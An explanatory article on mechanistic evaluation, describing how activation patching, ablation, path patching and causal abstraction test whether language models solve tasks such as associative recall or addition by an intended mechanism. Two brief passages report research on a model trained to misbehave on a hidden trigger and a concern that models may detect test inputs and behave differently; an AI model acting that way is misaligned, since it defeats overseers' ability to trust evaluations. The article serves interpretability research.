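# Mechanistic evaluation: testing by causal intervention whether a language model solves a task by the intended mechanism

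## What a benchmark score leaves out

Mechanistic evaluation tests how a language model, a system that generates text by predicting it one piece at a time, solves a task. The evaluator changes the model's internal state partway through a run and observes the effect on its answer. Most testing is instead behavioural, meaning that the evaluator looks only at outputs, typically by counting correct answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. This takes little time or money and measures something users care about. But two models can get the same score by different computations, and the difference may matter when either is given an input unlike those in the benchmark.

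### How a language model computes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector, called an activation, at every token position. The model uses the last layer's activation at the final position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine these computations, to improve the predictions. Developers choose the training procedure but don't write the algorithm the model learns.

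Most current language models are Transformers. A Transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. At each position, attention scores how well the current vector matches the vectors at all positions so far, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Both parts add their results to the existing vector, so an activation deep in the model is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats this sum as central because it lets researchers ask what each component added.

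A state space model works without attention. It carries a state along the text, an array of numbers whose size stays the same however long the text becomes. At each token the layer computes a new state from the old one, roughly

new state = A × old state + B × current input

where A and B are matrices, and then computes its output from the new state. In Mamba, a widely studied model of this type, the effective matrices vary with the current token, so the layer can retain some tokens and discard others.

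State space models are appealing because they need less computation than attention on long texts. Attention compares every position with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model does the same amount of computation for each token, however long the text is, but anything it will need later has to fit in its state. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* that state space models get impressive benchmark results but struggle to copy information from earlier in the text.

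### Associative recall and two ways to solve it

Associative recall is a synthetic task that isolates this kind of copying. The input lists pairs, each a key followed by its value, and then repeats one of the keys as a query. The model has to return the value that belongs to the queried key. Given the sequence

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

the right answer is 3, because 3 followed C the first time. The pairings change from one input to the next, so a model cannot simply store the answers in its weights during training. It has to get them from the text in front of it.

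Induction solves the task in two steps. First, an early layer adds information about the preceding token to the activation at the position of the 3, so that this activation carries both the 3 and the fact that C came before it. Then, at the final position, where the query C stands, a later layer finds the earlier position whose activation carries that C and copies the 3 from it. Transformers do something similar with ordinary prose. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", where attention components known as induction heads match the second "cat" to the first and raise the probability of "sat".

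Direct retrieval uses a single layer, which writes the answer at the query position. A state space layer can do this by storing each pair in its state as it processes the list, then retrieving what the state holds for C when C appears again. The layer must still link C to 3 internally, but it doesn't pass a joined pair at an intermediate position to the next layer.

The two solutions therefore differ in what information passes between layers. Under induction, the activation at the 3 carries information about C, and the final answer depends on it. Under direct retrieval, no such information passes through that position between layers.

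### Where accuracy stops helping

On the sequence above, both solutions output 3. More generally, if two models give the same answer to every item in a test set, any score computed from those answers will be the same for both, however the models produced them. A finer score, such as the probability each model assigns to the right answer, may show that one model is more confident than the other, but not why.

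Two models that agree on a test set may disagree on other inputs, so the difference between their mechanisms can matter in practice. In a recall task, for example, suppose a list has n keys and each value is a digit. The values can be filled in 10ⁿ ways. Since the query comes last, a model that relies on a fixed-size state needs a different state for each of them, or it will get some query wrong. That takes at least 3.3 bits per pair, which is about 13 bits for the four pairs above and more than 3,300 for a thousand pairs. A Transformer keeps activations for every earlier position, so its store grows with the list. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Samy Jelassi and colleagues to the same effect, that direct retrieval in state space models has asymptotically worse capacity than induction. The two solutions would score the same on a benchmark of short lists, and those scores would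 not show how they differ on long ones.

Real benchmarks usually raise more mundane worries. Test questions and their answers leak into the web text that models train on. Millière and Buckner write that on problems from the programming contest Codeforces that were not in its training data, GPT-4 did much worse than its reported performance. They also describe a 2023 dispute about false-belief stories, which psychologists use to test whether children can attribute mistaken beliefs to others. One researcher found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds. Another made small changes to the stories that still required the same inference, and performance fell sharply.

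A related problem is shortcuts, which are methods that work on a benchmark for reasons peculiar to that benchmark. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) give a clear example in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They tested whether BERT, an early Transformer, could decide if one sentence follows from another. BERT scored 90.8% on the standard test. The researchers then took sentences from the benchmark's training set and replaced a single noun with a more general or more specific one. Children who are holding flowers are holding plants, and BERT scored 94.4% on inferences like this. Negation reverses the inference, since children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers. BERT scored 2.2% on the negated items, where guessing would have given about 50%.

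A score that far below chance means BERT was answering almost exactly as if the word "not" were absent. This had hardly lowered its benchmark score, because only 38 of the benchmark's examples had negation in both sentences.

A behavioural test exposed the shortcut, and better ones will expose others, but someone has to guess which inputs will separate the intended method from a shortcut. Even when a model passes, the test doesn't establish which method it used. After further training on some negated items, BERT reached 90.0% on negated items with new word pairs. The researchers still considered this weak evidence that the model computed the relation between the two nouns and then reversed it, because passing such a test has no formal relationship to having any particular internal structure.

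Barez and colleagues also worry that recent systems may detect when an input looks like a test and respond differently than they would in ordinary use. If they do, test outputs are poor evidence of ordinary behaviour, however well the questions are chosen.

### Reading an activation and changing it

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, and for years the standard tool for this was the probe. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. If it succeeds on fresh examples, the activations carry information about that property, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

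*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three whole numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. In between, three units compute x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. A probe on the first unit recovers x + y perfectly, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

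An intervention shows that the network does not add the three numbers in two steps, even though its first unit holds the sum of the first two. That unit has the value 3 on the base input, (1, 2, 3), and 9 on a source input, (4, 5, 6). In what Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, we run the network on the base input, replace the unit's 3 with 9, and let the run continue. If the network added in two steps, the output would now be 9 + 3 = 12. It stays at 6 because nothing downstream depends on the unit.

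Millière and Buckner offer an everyday comparison. If block letters spelling a word were thrown into a pond, someone with a sufficiently good instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word.

In trained models too, being able to read information from a location doesn't show that the model uses it there. The same 2021 work examined a BERT model that scored 88.5% on a hard test of inference with several quantifiers, and looked for where the model computed the relation between two noun phrases. Probes could recover that relation from nearly every location tested, even after a correction for what a probe can learn by memorisation. Interchange interventions found only a few locations where the information affected the answer as the hypothesis predicted. A researcher using only probes would have had dozens of candidate locations and no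 grounds for choosing among them.

Probes are still useful for detection. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. Simple probes separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99% on a standard measure of detection. Detection requires only that the information be present in the model, but showing how the model reaches its answer also requires a causal intervention.

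### From mediation analysis to mechanistic evaluation

The idea of changing an intermediate quantity to see what it contributes comes from statistics, where James Robins and Sander Greenland (1992) and Judea Pearl (2001) developed causal mediation analysis. The standard example is a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The analyst wants to separate the drug's direct effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

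Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated a language model's internal components as mediators, the role aspirin has in the medical example. Given the text "The nurse said that", a model assigned "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Changing "nurse" to "man" changed these to 31.5% and 2.4%. To measure how much of the change passed through a given neuron, they kept the word "nurse" in the text and set only that neuron to the value it had taken with "man". Researchers can run a model on the same sentence repeatedly with different alterations, whereas a medical trial can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Much of the gender effect passed through relatively few components.

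This kind of measurement shows how much a component matters, but not what it computes. Geiger and colleagues investigated the latter in their work on negation the same year. They wrote down an algorithm that solves the task, with a variable for the relation between the swapped nouns, and used interventions to test whether BERT contained a counterpart to it. They reported that it did on large subsets of the data. They already treated "behavioral" and "structural" evaluation as two distinct ways of evaluating a model.

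The 2021 work gave the method a general form. The researcher states an algorithm, matches its variables to places in the network, and checks whether a swap in the network changes the output exactly as the corresponding swap in the algorithm would. The network in the example above failed this check because the swap did not produce 12. The theoretical paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the method to variables that a network spreads over many neurons and sets out how to measure an approximate match.

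According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020, to distinguish the study of circuits inside image models from methods that highlight important pixels. Many researchers now apply it more broadly to any inspection of a model's internals, including probes. The term "mechanistic evaluation" uses the narrow sense, which requires a causal claim about what happens between input and output.

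In 2025, Arora and colleagues proposed using such tests to compare architectures. Researchers had long used associative recall to compare Transformers with their rivals, and had designed new architectures around it, but they had measured success by outputs alone. Arora and colleagues considered this a missed opportunity, because a synthetic task isolates one behaviour and its designers usually have a particular solution in mind. For recall, that solution is to store the key's association at the position of the value, and an evaluator can check for it directly. Arora and colleagues trained small models of seven architectures, ran this check, and found that models with similar accuracy could differ in how they recalled a value. They would still measure accuracy, which they consider necessary for interpreting the mechanistic results.

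## Stating the intended mechanism so that a test can refute it

Before testing whether a model solves a task by the intended mechanism, an evaluator has to say what that mechanism is. A usable claim predicts the model's output after a specific change to its internal state, so that a different output counts against the claim. "The model looks up the value that goes with the key" is too vague, because the evaluator could fit almost any result to it afterwards. Researchers usually write a usable claim as a causal model.

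### The task as a causal model

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for computing each variable from others. Input variables hold the task's input and depend on nothing else. Output variables hold the answer, and nothing depends on them. Anything in between is an intermediate variable. For the task of adding three numbers a, b and c, one causal model is

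p = a + b

output = p + c

where p is the intermediate variable. To run the model, we set the inputs and compute the rest in order. To intervene on it, we ignore the rule for one variable, hold that variable at a value of our choosing, and compute everything after it as usual.

The intermediate variable p makes this a claim about mechanism. As *Causal Abstraction* notes, a model with only two variables, an input that causes an output, can represent any behaviour. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, add that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, if only because one can always add useless steps. Correct sums are therefore no evidence for p = a + b over rival hypotheses that predict the same sums. On an ordinary input p always equals a + b, and algorithms that agree on every input can be distinguished only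 by breaking that link, for example by setting p to 9 while a is 1 and b is 2.

So the evaluator has to state what the output would be in that case. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the general principle that having a particular causal structure means satisfying a set of "what if" statements about interventions. A claim that says only that a network computes a + b somewhere inside leaves those statements out.

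### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly on every input, and we want to know what it stores at one site (a particular component, layer and token position). The base input is (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 7), whose sum is 16. We perform an interchange intervention by replacing the base run's activation at the site with the source run's.

If the site stores a + b, it now holds 4 + 5 = 9. The network still has c = 3 from the base input, so the output should be 12. If the site stores b + c, it now holds 12, and adding a = 1 gives 13. If it stores only a, it now holds 4, and the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. These predictions assume that the numbers not stored at the site reach the output by some other route. The three causal models give the same answer to every addition problem, but they predict different outputs under this intervention.

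The choice of source determines whether the test can distinguish the a + b model from the b + c model. With the source (4, 5, 6), which Geiger and colleagues used in their 2021 example, the a + b model also predicts 12, but so does the b + c model, since 1 + 11 is 12. The output after a swap is the base sum plus the differences between source and base for the numbers that the site carries. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so the output shows how many numbers the site carries but not which ones.

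Even the source (4, 5, 7) doesn't distinguish all the rival hypotheses, because the output is 9 whether the site stores only a or only b. The source (2, 4, 7) increases the three inputs by 1, 2 and 4. No two subsets of these increases have the same sum, so each hypothesis about what the site stores predicts a different output.

| What the site carries | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
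|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 | 13 |

Whichever source we choose, a site that holds a and b as two separate numbers gives the same output after the swap as a site that holds their sum, because the swap replaces both numbers at once. To claim that the network has already added them, we'd also have to show that no part of the site carries a alone.

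Pîslar and colleagues encountered this in GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer Transformer, which they trained further until it could add three numbers a, b and c, each from 1 to 10, without error. They tested rival causal models at each layer: one for each single number, one for the sum of each pair and one for the full sum. Up to layer 4, they could find parts of the activations that carried each number separately. By layer 11, they could find only the full sum. In between, no model of a partial sum fit perfectly, though a + b fit better than b + c or a + c. They attributed this difference to the direction of attention, since a Transformer can attend to the first number while processing the second but can't attend to the third.

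The full-sum model fit perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where the network hadn't added anything yet. They swapped a part of the activations that carried everything the output needed, so the output became the source's answer. They call this the trivial model, and it never fails because it doesn't specify how the network reaches the answer.

### When an algorithm describes a network

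A network has thousands of numbers where the algorithm has p, so we need to know when the algorithm faithfully describes the network. Philosophers have long asked the same question about brains. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), early answers required only a mapping from the system's physical states to computational states that made the transitions match. Objections then convinced many philosophers that this requirement was far too easy to satisfy.

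Causal abstraction asks for more. We first match each variable of the algorithm to a group of the network's activations, with a translation from the values of those activations to the values of the variable. The algorithm is a faithful higher-level description if, for every intervention that the match covers,

translation of the altered network's run = run of the algorithm altered in the corresponding way

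In other words, the two have to agree about what would happen under each intervention as well as about what ordinarily happens.

*Causal Abstraction* gives an example small enough to check completely. The task is to look at two pairs of shapes and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the base input, triangle–triangle and triangle–square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input, square–triangle and triangle–triangle, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also "false". If we replace the base run's result for the first pair with the source run's, neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm predicts "true", which neither input gives by itself.

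The researchers built a network by hand to implement this algorithm. Four of its neurons correspond to the result for the first pair, and four others to the result for the second. Each of the four places can hold one of three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping either result alone. Swapping both results, each from its own source, gives another 531,441 combinations. The network matched the algorithm on all of them.

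The algorithm ignores the neurons that match none of its variables, treats each group of four neurons as one variable, and reduces the group's continuous values to true or false. It still describes the network faithfully, because nothing it leaves out changes an answer under the interventions it covers. The algorithm can also have far fewer connections than the network. Geiger and colleagues note that in a network that adds three numbers, the activations that stand for a + b may depend on c and even correlate with it, as long as the information they carry about c has no downstream effect.

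The mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations is part of the claim. When a swap fails, the network may use a different algorithm, or it may use the right one at a site the evaluator didn't try. Evaluators therefore search over many sites, but if the mapping is flexible enough, almost any algorithm will fit almost any network, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves under certain assumptions. A claim that a test can refute has to specify which sites the evaluator will search and which mappings are allowed.

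### A full model or a few conditions

A full causal model is easiest to write when the task's designer already has an algorithm. For example, the correct labels in the hard inference benchmark on which BERT scored 88.5% come from a tree-shaped procedure that finds the relation between matching words, then between the phrases containing them, and finally between the sentences. Geiger and colleagues used that procedure as their causal model and tested each node separately. For each one, they wrote a smaller model with one intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two object phrases, and looked for that variable in BERT.

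Many tasks don't come with such a procedure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose that the evaluator instead write a short list of "non-negotiable rules" that any circuit that reliably solves the task must satisfy. The rules specify what information the model must use and what must make no difference, and researchers must be able to check them with ordinary interventions. The paper gives three rules for its example, a model that writes database queries.

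For associative recall, such a list could have just two conditions. The answer must depend on the value paired with the queried key, and must not depend on the values paired with other keys. Induction and direct retrieval both satisfy these conditions. A model that always returns the value from the last pair fails both whenever the queried key is in an earlier pair.

A list of necessary conditions is enough if the evaluator only wants to reject models, since one clear failure rules out the mechanism. Passing is much weaker evidence, because many algorithms may satisfy the same list. To say which algorithm a model uses, or whether two models use the same one, the evaluator needs a causal model with intermediate variables and rival causal models that make different predictions. When Arora and colleagues compared architectures on recall, they needed a prediction about what the activation at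 the value's position carries, because the two conditions above wouldn't have distinguished induction from direct retrieval.

### Who decides what is intended

Very few tasks have only one correct algorithm. Even three numbers can be added in several orders. In another experiment, Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate short logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". A program could work outwards from inside the brackets, or it could first rewrite the expression as "X or not Y". Both methods always give the right answer, and nothing in the task favours either.

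Habibi and colleagues limit their proposal to tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm, such as retrieval or parsing. They exclude open-ended and creative writing, where several different algorithms may be equally valid. Broad abilities pose a similar problem, since there is no agreed causal model of reasoning, for example, to test a network against. Millière and Buckner observe that benchmarks often target "understanding" or "reasoning", which are abstract, have many facets, and get their meaning implicitly from human psychology.

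When a task has an intended algorithm, the evaluator or task designer usually chose it, and the choice can be contentious. For example, comparative psychologists tested whether animals have the concepts of same and different by showing an animal two red shapes and having it choose the matching pair, which was two blue shapes rather than a red one and a blue one. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, recount how later experiments found that certain animals responded only to how much variety a set of items contained. Whether this counts as solving the task depends on the purpose of the test. An experimenter who wanted to know if the animal could reason about relations would say no. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers must make sure a task can be solved only with the ability they want to test. Because this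 is very hard to show, they also recommend looking at the model's internals.

The evaluator also chooses how much detail to include. *Causal Abstraction* borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. The same work describes a sorting algorithm at several levels, including each comparison between neighbouring items, the state of the list after each pass, and the sorted result alone.

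A more detailed hypothesis can fail a test in more ways. In the logic experiment, Pîslar and colleagues measured a hypothesis's strength by the share of inputs for which it made any claim about intermediate steps. Each single causal model they compared with combinations fit perfectly on at most about half of the 64 inputs. One combination, which applied different causal models to different inputs, fit perfectly on 88%. An evaluator who required a single model for every input would have rejected a description that was right for most inputs.

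A sensible causal model has just enough detail to distinguish the intended mechanism from the alternative that worries the evaluator. For example, if the evaluator worries that recall will fail on long lists because a fixed-size state runs out of room, the causal model needs a variable for the joined key and value at the value's position, but it doesn't need to specify how the layer joined them.

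### Sound but unfamiliar solutions

The usual way to come up with an intended mechanism is to ask how a person would do the task, as Geiger and colleagues did when they introduced their addition example. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn that this can lead to "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that if a model does as well as people but by a different method, its method must lack generality. Their example is also addition. A model that has memorised an enormous table of sums isn't competent at adding, because it has no way to work out a sum outside the table, but a model that has learned a general algorithm is competent, even if no human has ever added that way. They think the human method is a reasonable template for starting the search, but that a model shouldn't have to match it to pass.

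Familiarity alone doesn't seem to be a good enough reason for choosing an intended mechanism, which rules out some evaluations. Generality is a good reason, but the evaluator then has to say over what range of inputs the mechanism should work. For example, a table with 1,000 entries could cover every way to add three whole numbers from 1 to 10. It would be perfectly reliable on that task but would fail on 11 + 2 + 3.

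A model may also contain more than one mechanism. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small Transformers that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. One study found that a network had already formed a general algorithm while memorised answers still interfered with it, and test performance suffered until later training removed the memorised answers. So the evaluator should also say whether the intended mechanism has to produce the answers on its own or only has to be present.

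Rules like those Habibi and colleagues propose are a natural reply to the charge of chauvinism, because a condition that every reliable solution must satisfy can't fail a sound solution for being strange. But it is hard to find such conditions that also concern the inside of the model. Any reliable solution to recall has to depend on the right value, but an evaluator can check that without intervening on the model, by changing the value in the text and reading the answer. Conditions about where or how the model does the work are more informative, but harder to justify as necessary. For example, one of the three rules for database queries requires the same layer to work across different inputs. A model that used different layers for different queries would fail this rule but might still be reliable.

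Some requirements about internal structure therefore need a different defence, based on a particular problem that models without the structure run into. The case for induction over direct retrieval is an example, because it depends on what happens to a fixed-size state as lists grow. Someone who only uses short lists could reasonably accept either mechanism.

If a model fails the stated test but still answers reliably over the range that matters, it probably uses a mechanism nobody wrote down. Millière and Rathkopf describe research on language models as a cycle in which researchers revise their ideas about an ability in light of findings about mechanisms, and then reinterpret those findings in light of the revised ideas. They think this cycle may lead researchers far from the human-like abilities they first looked for. The evaluator can write the new mechanism as another causal model, but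 should test it on new pairs of inputs because the old results suggested it.

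## Building the intervention: input pairs, sites and replacement values

The procedure for testing a stated mechanism is short and hardly varies between studies. But the result depends on which inputs the evaluators pair, which run they alter, where they alter it, and what values they insert.

### Three runs of the model

An interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, takes three runs. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on presenting these methods to non-experts, illustrates it with two prompts. The model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out where the model holds the information that separates the two answers, we take the first prompt as the source input and the second as the base input, and then:

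1. Run the model on the source input and store the activation at the chosen site.
2. Run the model on the base input and record its output.
3. Run the model on the base input again, but overwrite the activation at the site with the stored one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the new output with the other two.

In pseudocode:

```
source_run  = run(model, source_input)
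stored      = source_run.activation[site]    # site: component, layer, position

base_run    = run(model, base_input)
altered_run = run(model, base_input, overwrite = {site: stored})

compare altered_run.output with base_run.output and source_run.output
```

The weights stay the same throughout. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the stored activation was enough to produce the source's answer in the base's context. *PatchLens* treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was somewhere else, but the model may hold the same information in two places, in which case replacing one copy leaves the other.

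Each altered run covers only one site and one pair of inputs, so researchers usually repeat the run for every layer and position, over hundreds of pairs, and average the results.

### Which token to change

The two inputs should differ in one relevant respect and line up token by token, so that each position has the same role in both. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had models classify statements as true or false, and made each false statement by changing only the asserted fact in a true one. They kept only pairs where the model classified both statements correctly. Swapping activations won't show how a model retrieves the Colosseum's location if the model can't retrieve it.

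For associative recall, Arora and colleagues change the key. In the sequence

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

suppose we change the first C to B. The query C now matches nothing in the list, so the model can no longer work out that the answer is 3. We then restore a single activation from the original run and see whether the 3 comes back. Arora and colleagues do this at the input of the second layer, once the first layer has had a chance to move information between positions.

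Changing the value or the query would also remove the answer, but we would learn less from the restorations. The table shows which position brings back the 3 when we restore it at the second layer's input.

| Token changed | Induction | Direct retrieval in the first layer | Direct retrieval in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key (C to B) | Value | Query | Key |
| Value (3 to 7) | Value | Query | Value |
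| Query (C to F) | Query | Query | Query |

Changing the key separates the mechanisms because each one depends on a different position at the second layer's input. By that point, a model that uses induction has already stored information about the key at the value's position, and a model that retrieves directly in the first layer has already written the answer at the query. A model that does the whole retrieval in the second layer still has to read the key from the key's own position.

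When the value changes, induction looks the same as direct retrieval in the second layer, because the value's position contains the 3 whether or not the model has joined it to C. When the query changes, all three mechanisms look the same.

### Restorations that succeed by construction

Suppose we instead restored the activation at the key's position before the first layer. At that point each activation is just the vector for its token, and the original and corrupted inputs differ in only one token. Putting the original vector back recreates the original input, so even an untrained model would pass this test, because everything it computes afterwards, including the probability of the answer, would be identical to the original run.

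Restoring the last layer's activation at the final position also always restores the output. So does restoring every position at any one layer, because the later layers compute only from that layer's activations. In general, a restoration has to succeed if the restored sites cover every route from the changed token to the answer, and it has to fail if the activations at those sites were the same in both runs, as they are at positions before the changed token.

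Success at the value's position is informative because we did not change the value token, so information about the key can only be there if the first layer moved it. In any model, the difference between the two runs has to pass through some set of positions at the second layer's input, and restoring all of them would work. The evaluator therefore learns about the mechanism from which positions those are.

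Sites with a guaranteed outcome are still useful for catching programming errors. If restoring the original token vector doesn't give the original probabilities, the code has a bug.

### Restoring a corrupted run or damaging a sound one

In a restoration, the corrupted input is the base and the original is the source. This tests whether a site is sufficient, meaning that its original activation brings back the answer while the rest of the run stays corrupted. We can also swap the roles and damage the original run by inserting one activation from the corrupted run. This tests whether the site is necessary, meaning that the answer disappears when only that site is corrupted.

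Restoring a site and damaging it can give different results. If two components can each produce the answer alone, restoring either one recovers the answer, but damaging only one has no effect because the other still produces it. An evaluator who only damages sites, one at a time, will therefore miss such duplicates. If the answer requires both components, damaging either one loses the answer, but restoring only one does not recover it, so an evaluator who only restores single sites will miss components that depend on each other.

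Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Each attention layer in a Transformer consists of several heads, which attend to the text separately and add their results. In GPT-2 small, some late heads, known as name movers, copy the right name to the output. Earlier heads detect that "John" has already appeared.

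Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested the effects of restoring and damaging each of the 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. They measured the margin between the model's logits for the right and wrong names. Restoring one name mover increased the margin by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did, but damaging it reduced the margin by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. By contrast, restoring any of the nine heads that help to detect the repeated name had almost no effect, because the rest of the run lacked what they needed to be useful, but all nine ranked among the top 26 when damaged.

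Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two effects an interaction. For the name mover it is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. It measures how far the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model, and they prove that

size of interaction ≤ shift in the component × shift in everything that bypasses it × curvature of the later computation

The "shifts" are the changes in activations between the two inputs, and the curvature is zero if the later computation only adds its inputs. Similar inputs therefore tend to give similar results in both directions. When the inputs differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

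A swap can only reveal computations that differ between the two inputs, so the most similar pair is not always the best. If the corrupted prompt only exchanges "Mary" and "John", it still has a repeated name, and the heads that detect repetition compute much the same thing in both runs. Ranking heads by damage with such pairs would leave all four of the model's known induction heads outside the top 26, whereas with three unrelated names one of them ranked second. It seems better to choose the pair according to the mechanism under test and then run it in both directions.

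### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with zero, its average output or its output on an arbitrary other input. The aim is only to remove the component's contribution, so ablation doesn't test for a specific new answer as an interchange intervention does. It is convenient when there is no natural source input.

Zero sounds like the most thorough way to remove something, but zero isn't always neutral. Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement on a scale they call the dose:

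dose = (replacement − midpoint) / (ordinary activation − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between a neuron's activations on a true statement and on its false partner. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, which removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces it with the neuron's activation on the other statement in the pair.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the paired false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of (0 − 4) / (5 − 4) = −4, which reverses the neuron's signal and makes it four times as strong instead of removing it. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 4.5, replacing the activation with that average gives a dose of 0.5 and leaves half the signal. For another pair, with activations of 4.1 and 3.9, the same average gives a dose of 5, so the same method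 halves the signal in one pair and makes it five times as strong in the other.

An activation taken from an arbitrary other input is a value the model does produce, but the result depends on the input chosen. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average, these reduced the ablated layer's own contribution to about zero, but results varied so much between individual replacements that the researchers recommend a fairly large sample.

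Ablation also has a side effect through normalisation, which rescales the activation to a standard size before the model converts it to an output. Removing a component usually makes the activation smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, a small Transformer, on the tokens where the head contributed most. Amplification occurred on 100% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with zero, 98.75% with its average and 90.66% with its output on other text. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping to predict it.

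A matched source input avoids much of this, because we know how it differs from the base. If there is no such input, averaging over many replacements from related inputs is probably the next best choice. Zero makes sense mainly when the evaluator has checked that it is close to the component's usual output.

### Layers, components, paths and subspaces

The site can be as large as a whole layer or as small as part of one activation. Replacing everything at one position between two layers can show that the relevant information has reached that position, but not which component brought it there. To find that out, we can replace the output of a single component, such as one attention head.

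Arora and colleagues intervene at the input and output of each layer and of the parts within it. If restoring the activation at the value's position fails at the first layer's input but works at its output, that layer has moved the key to that position. If restoring only the attention output there also works, attention moved it.

McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's total, direct and indirect effects on the answer. To measure the total effect, they change the component and let everything downstream respond. To measure the direct effect, they hold every other component at its output from the original run, so the change reaches the answer only through what the component itself adds to the final activation. The indirect effect is the part that passes through other components.

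Path patching extends this to a connection between any two components, a sender and a receiver. Because activations in a Transformer are sums, we can calculate what the receiver would have received if only the sender had changed:

altered input = base input − sender's base output + sender's source output

We run the receiver on this altered input, leave the inputs of all other components between the two unchanged, and let the receiver's new output affect the rest of the model. For recall by induction, the sender would be the first layer's attention at the value's position, and the receiver would be the second layer's attention. Changing this path alone should alter the answer. Such a result is more specific than finding that both components matter, but the number of possible paths grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

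Sometimes the information we want doesn't correspond to any whole component or single neuron. For example, a site might have two neurons that store a + b and a − b. With a = 1 and b = 2 in the base, the neurons hold (3, −1). With a = 4 and b = 7 in the source, they hold (11, −3). If we want to change only a, swapping the first neuron gives (11, −1), which corresponds to a = 5 and b = 6 instead of the intended a = 4 and b = 2.

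We can instead convert the two activations to a and b, replace a, and convert back. This gives (6, 2), which corresponds to a = 4 and b = 2, as intended. Distributed alignment search is a common method for finding such conversions. It keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a linear alignment map, adjusting it until swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Because the map is trained to produce these outputs, a positive result needs further checks, which we discuss with the other reasons to doubt such results.

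### Internal states the model never produces

When we swap a whole activation, the new vector is one the model does produce, but it may not fit the rest of the run. In the restored recall run, for example, the activation at the 3 encodes that C came before it, although the text contains B. We can't avoid such mismatches entirely, because the intervention works by breaking a link that always holds on ordinary inputs.

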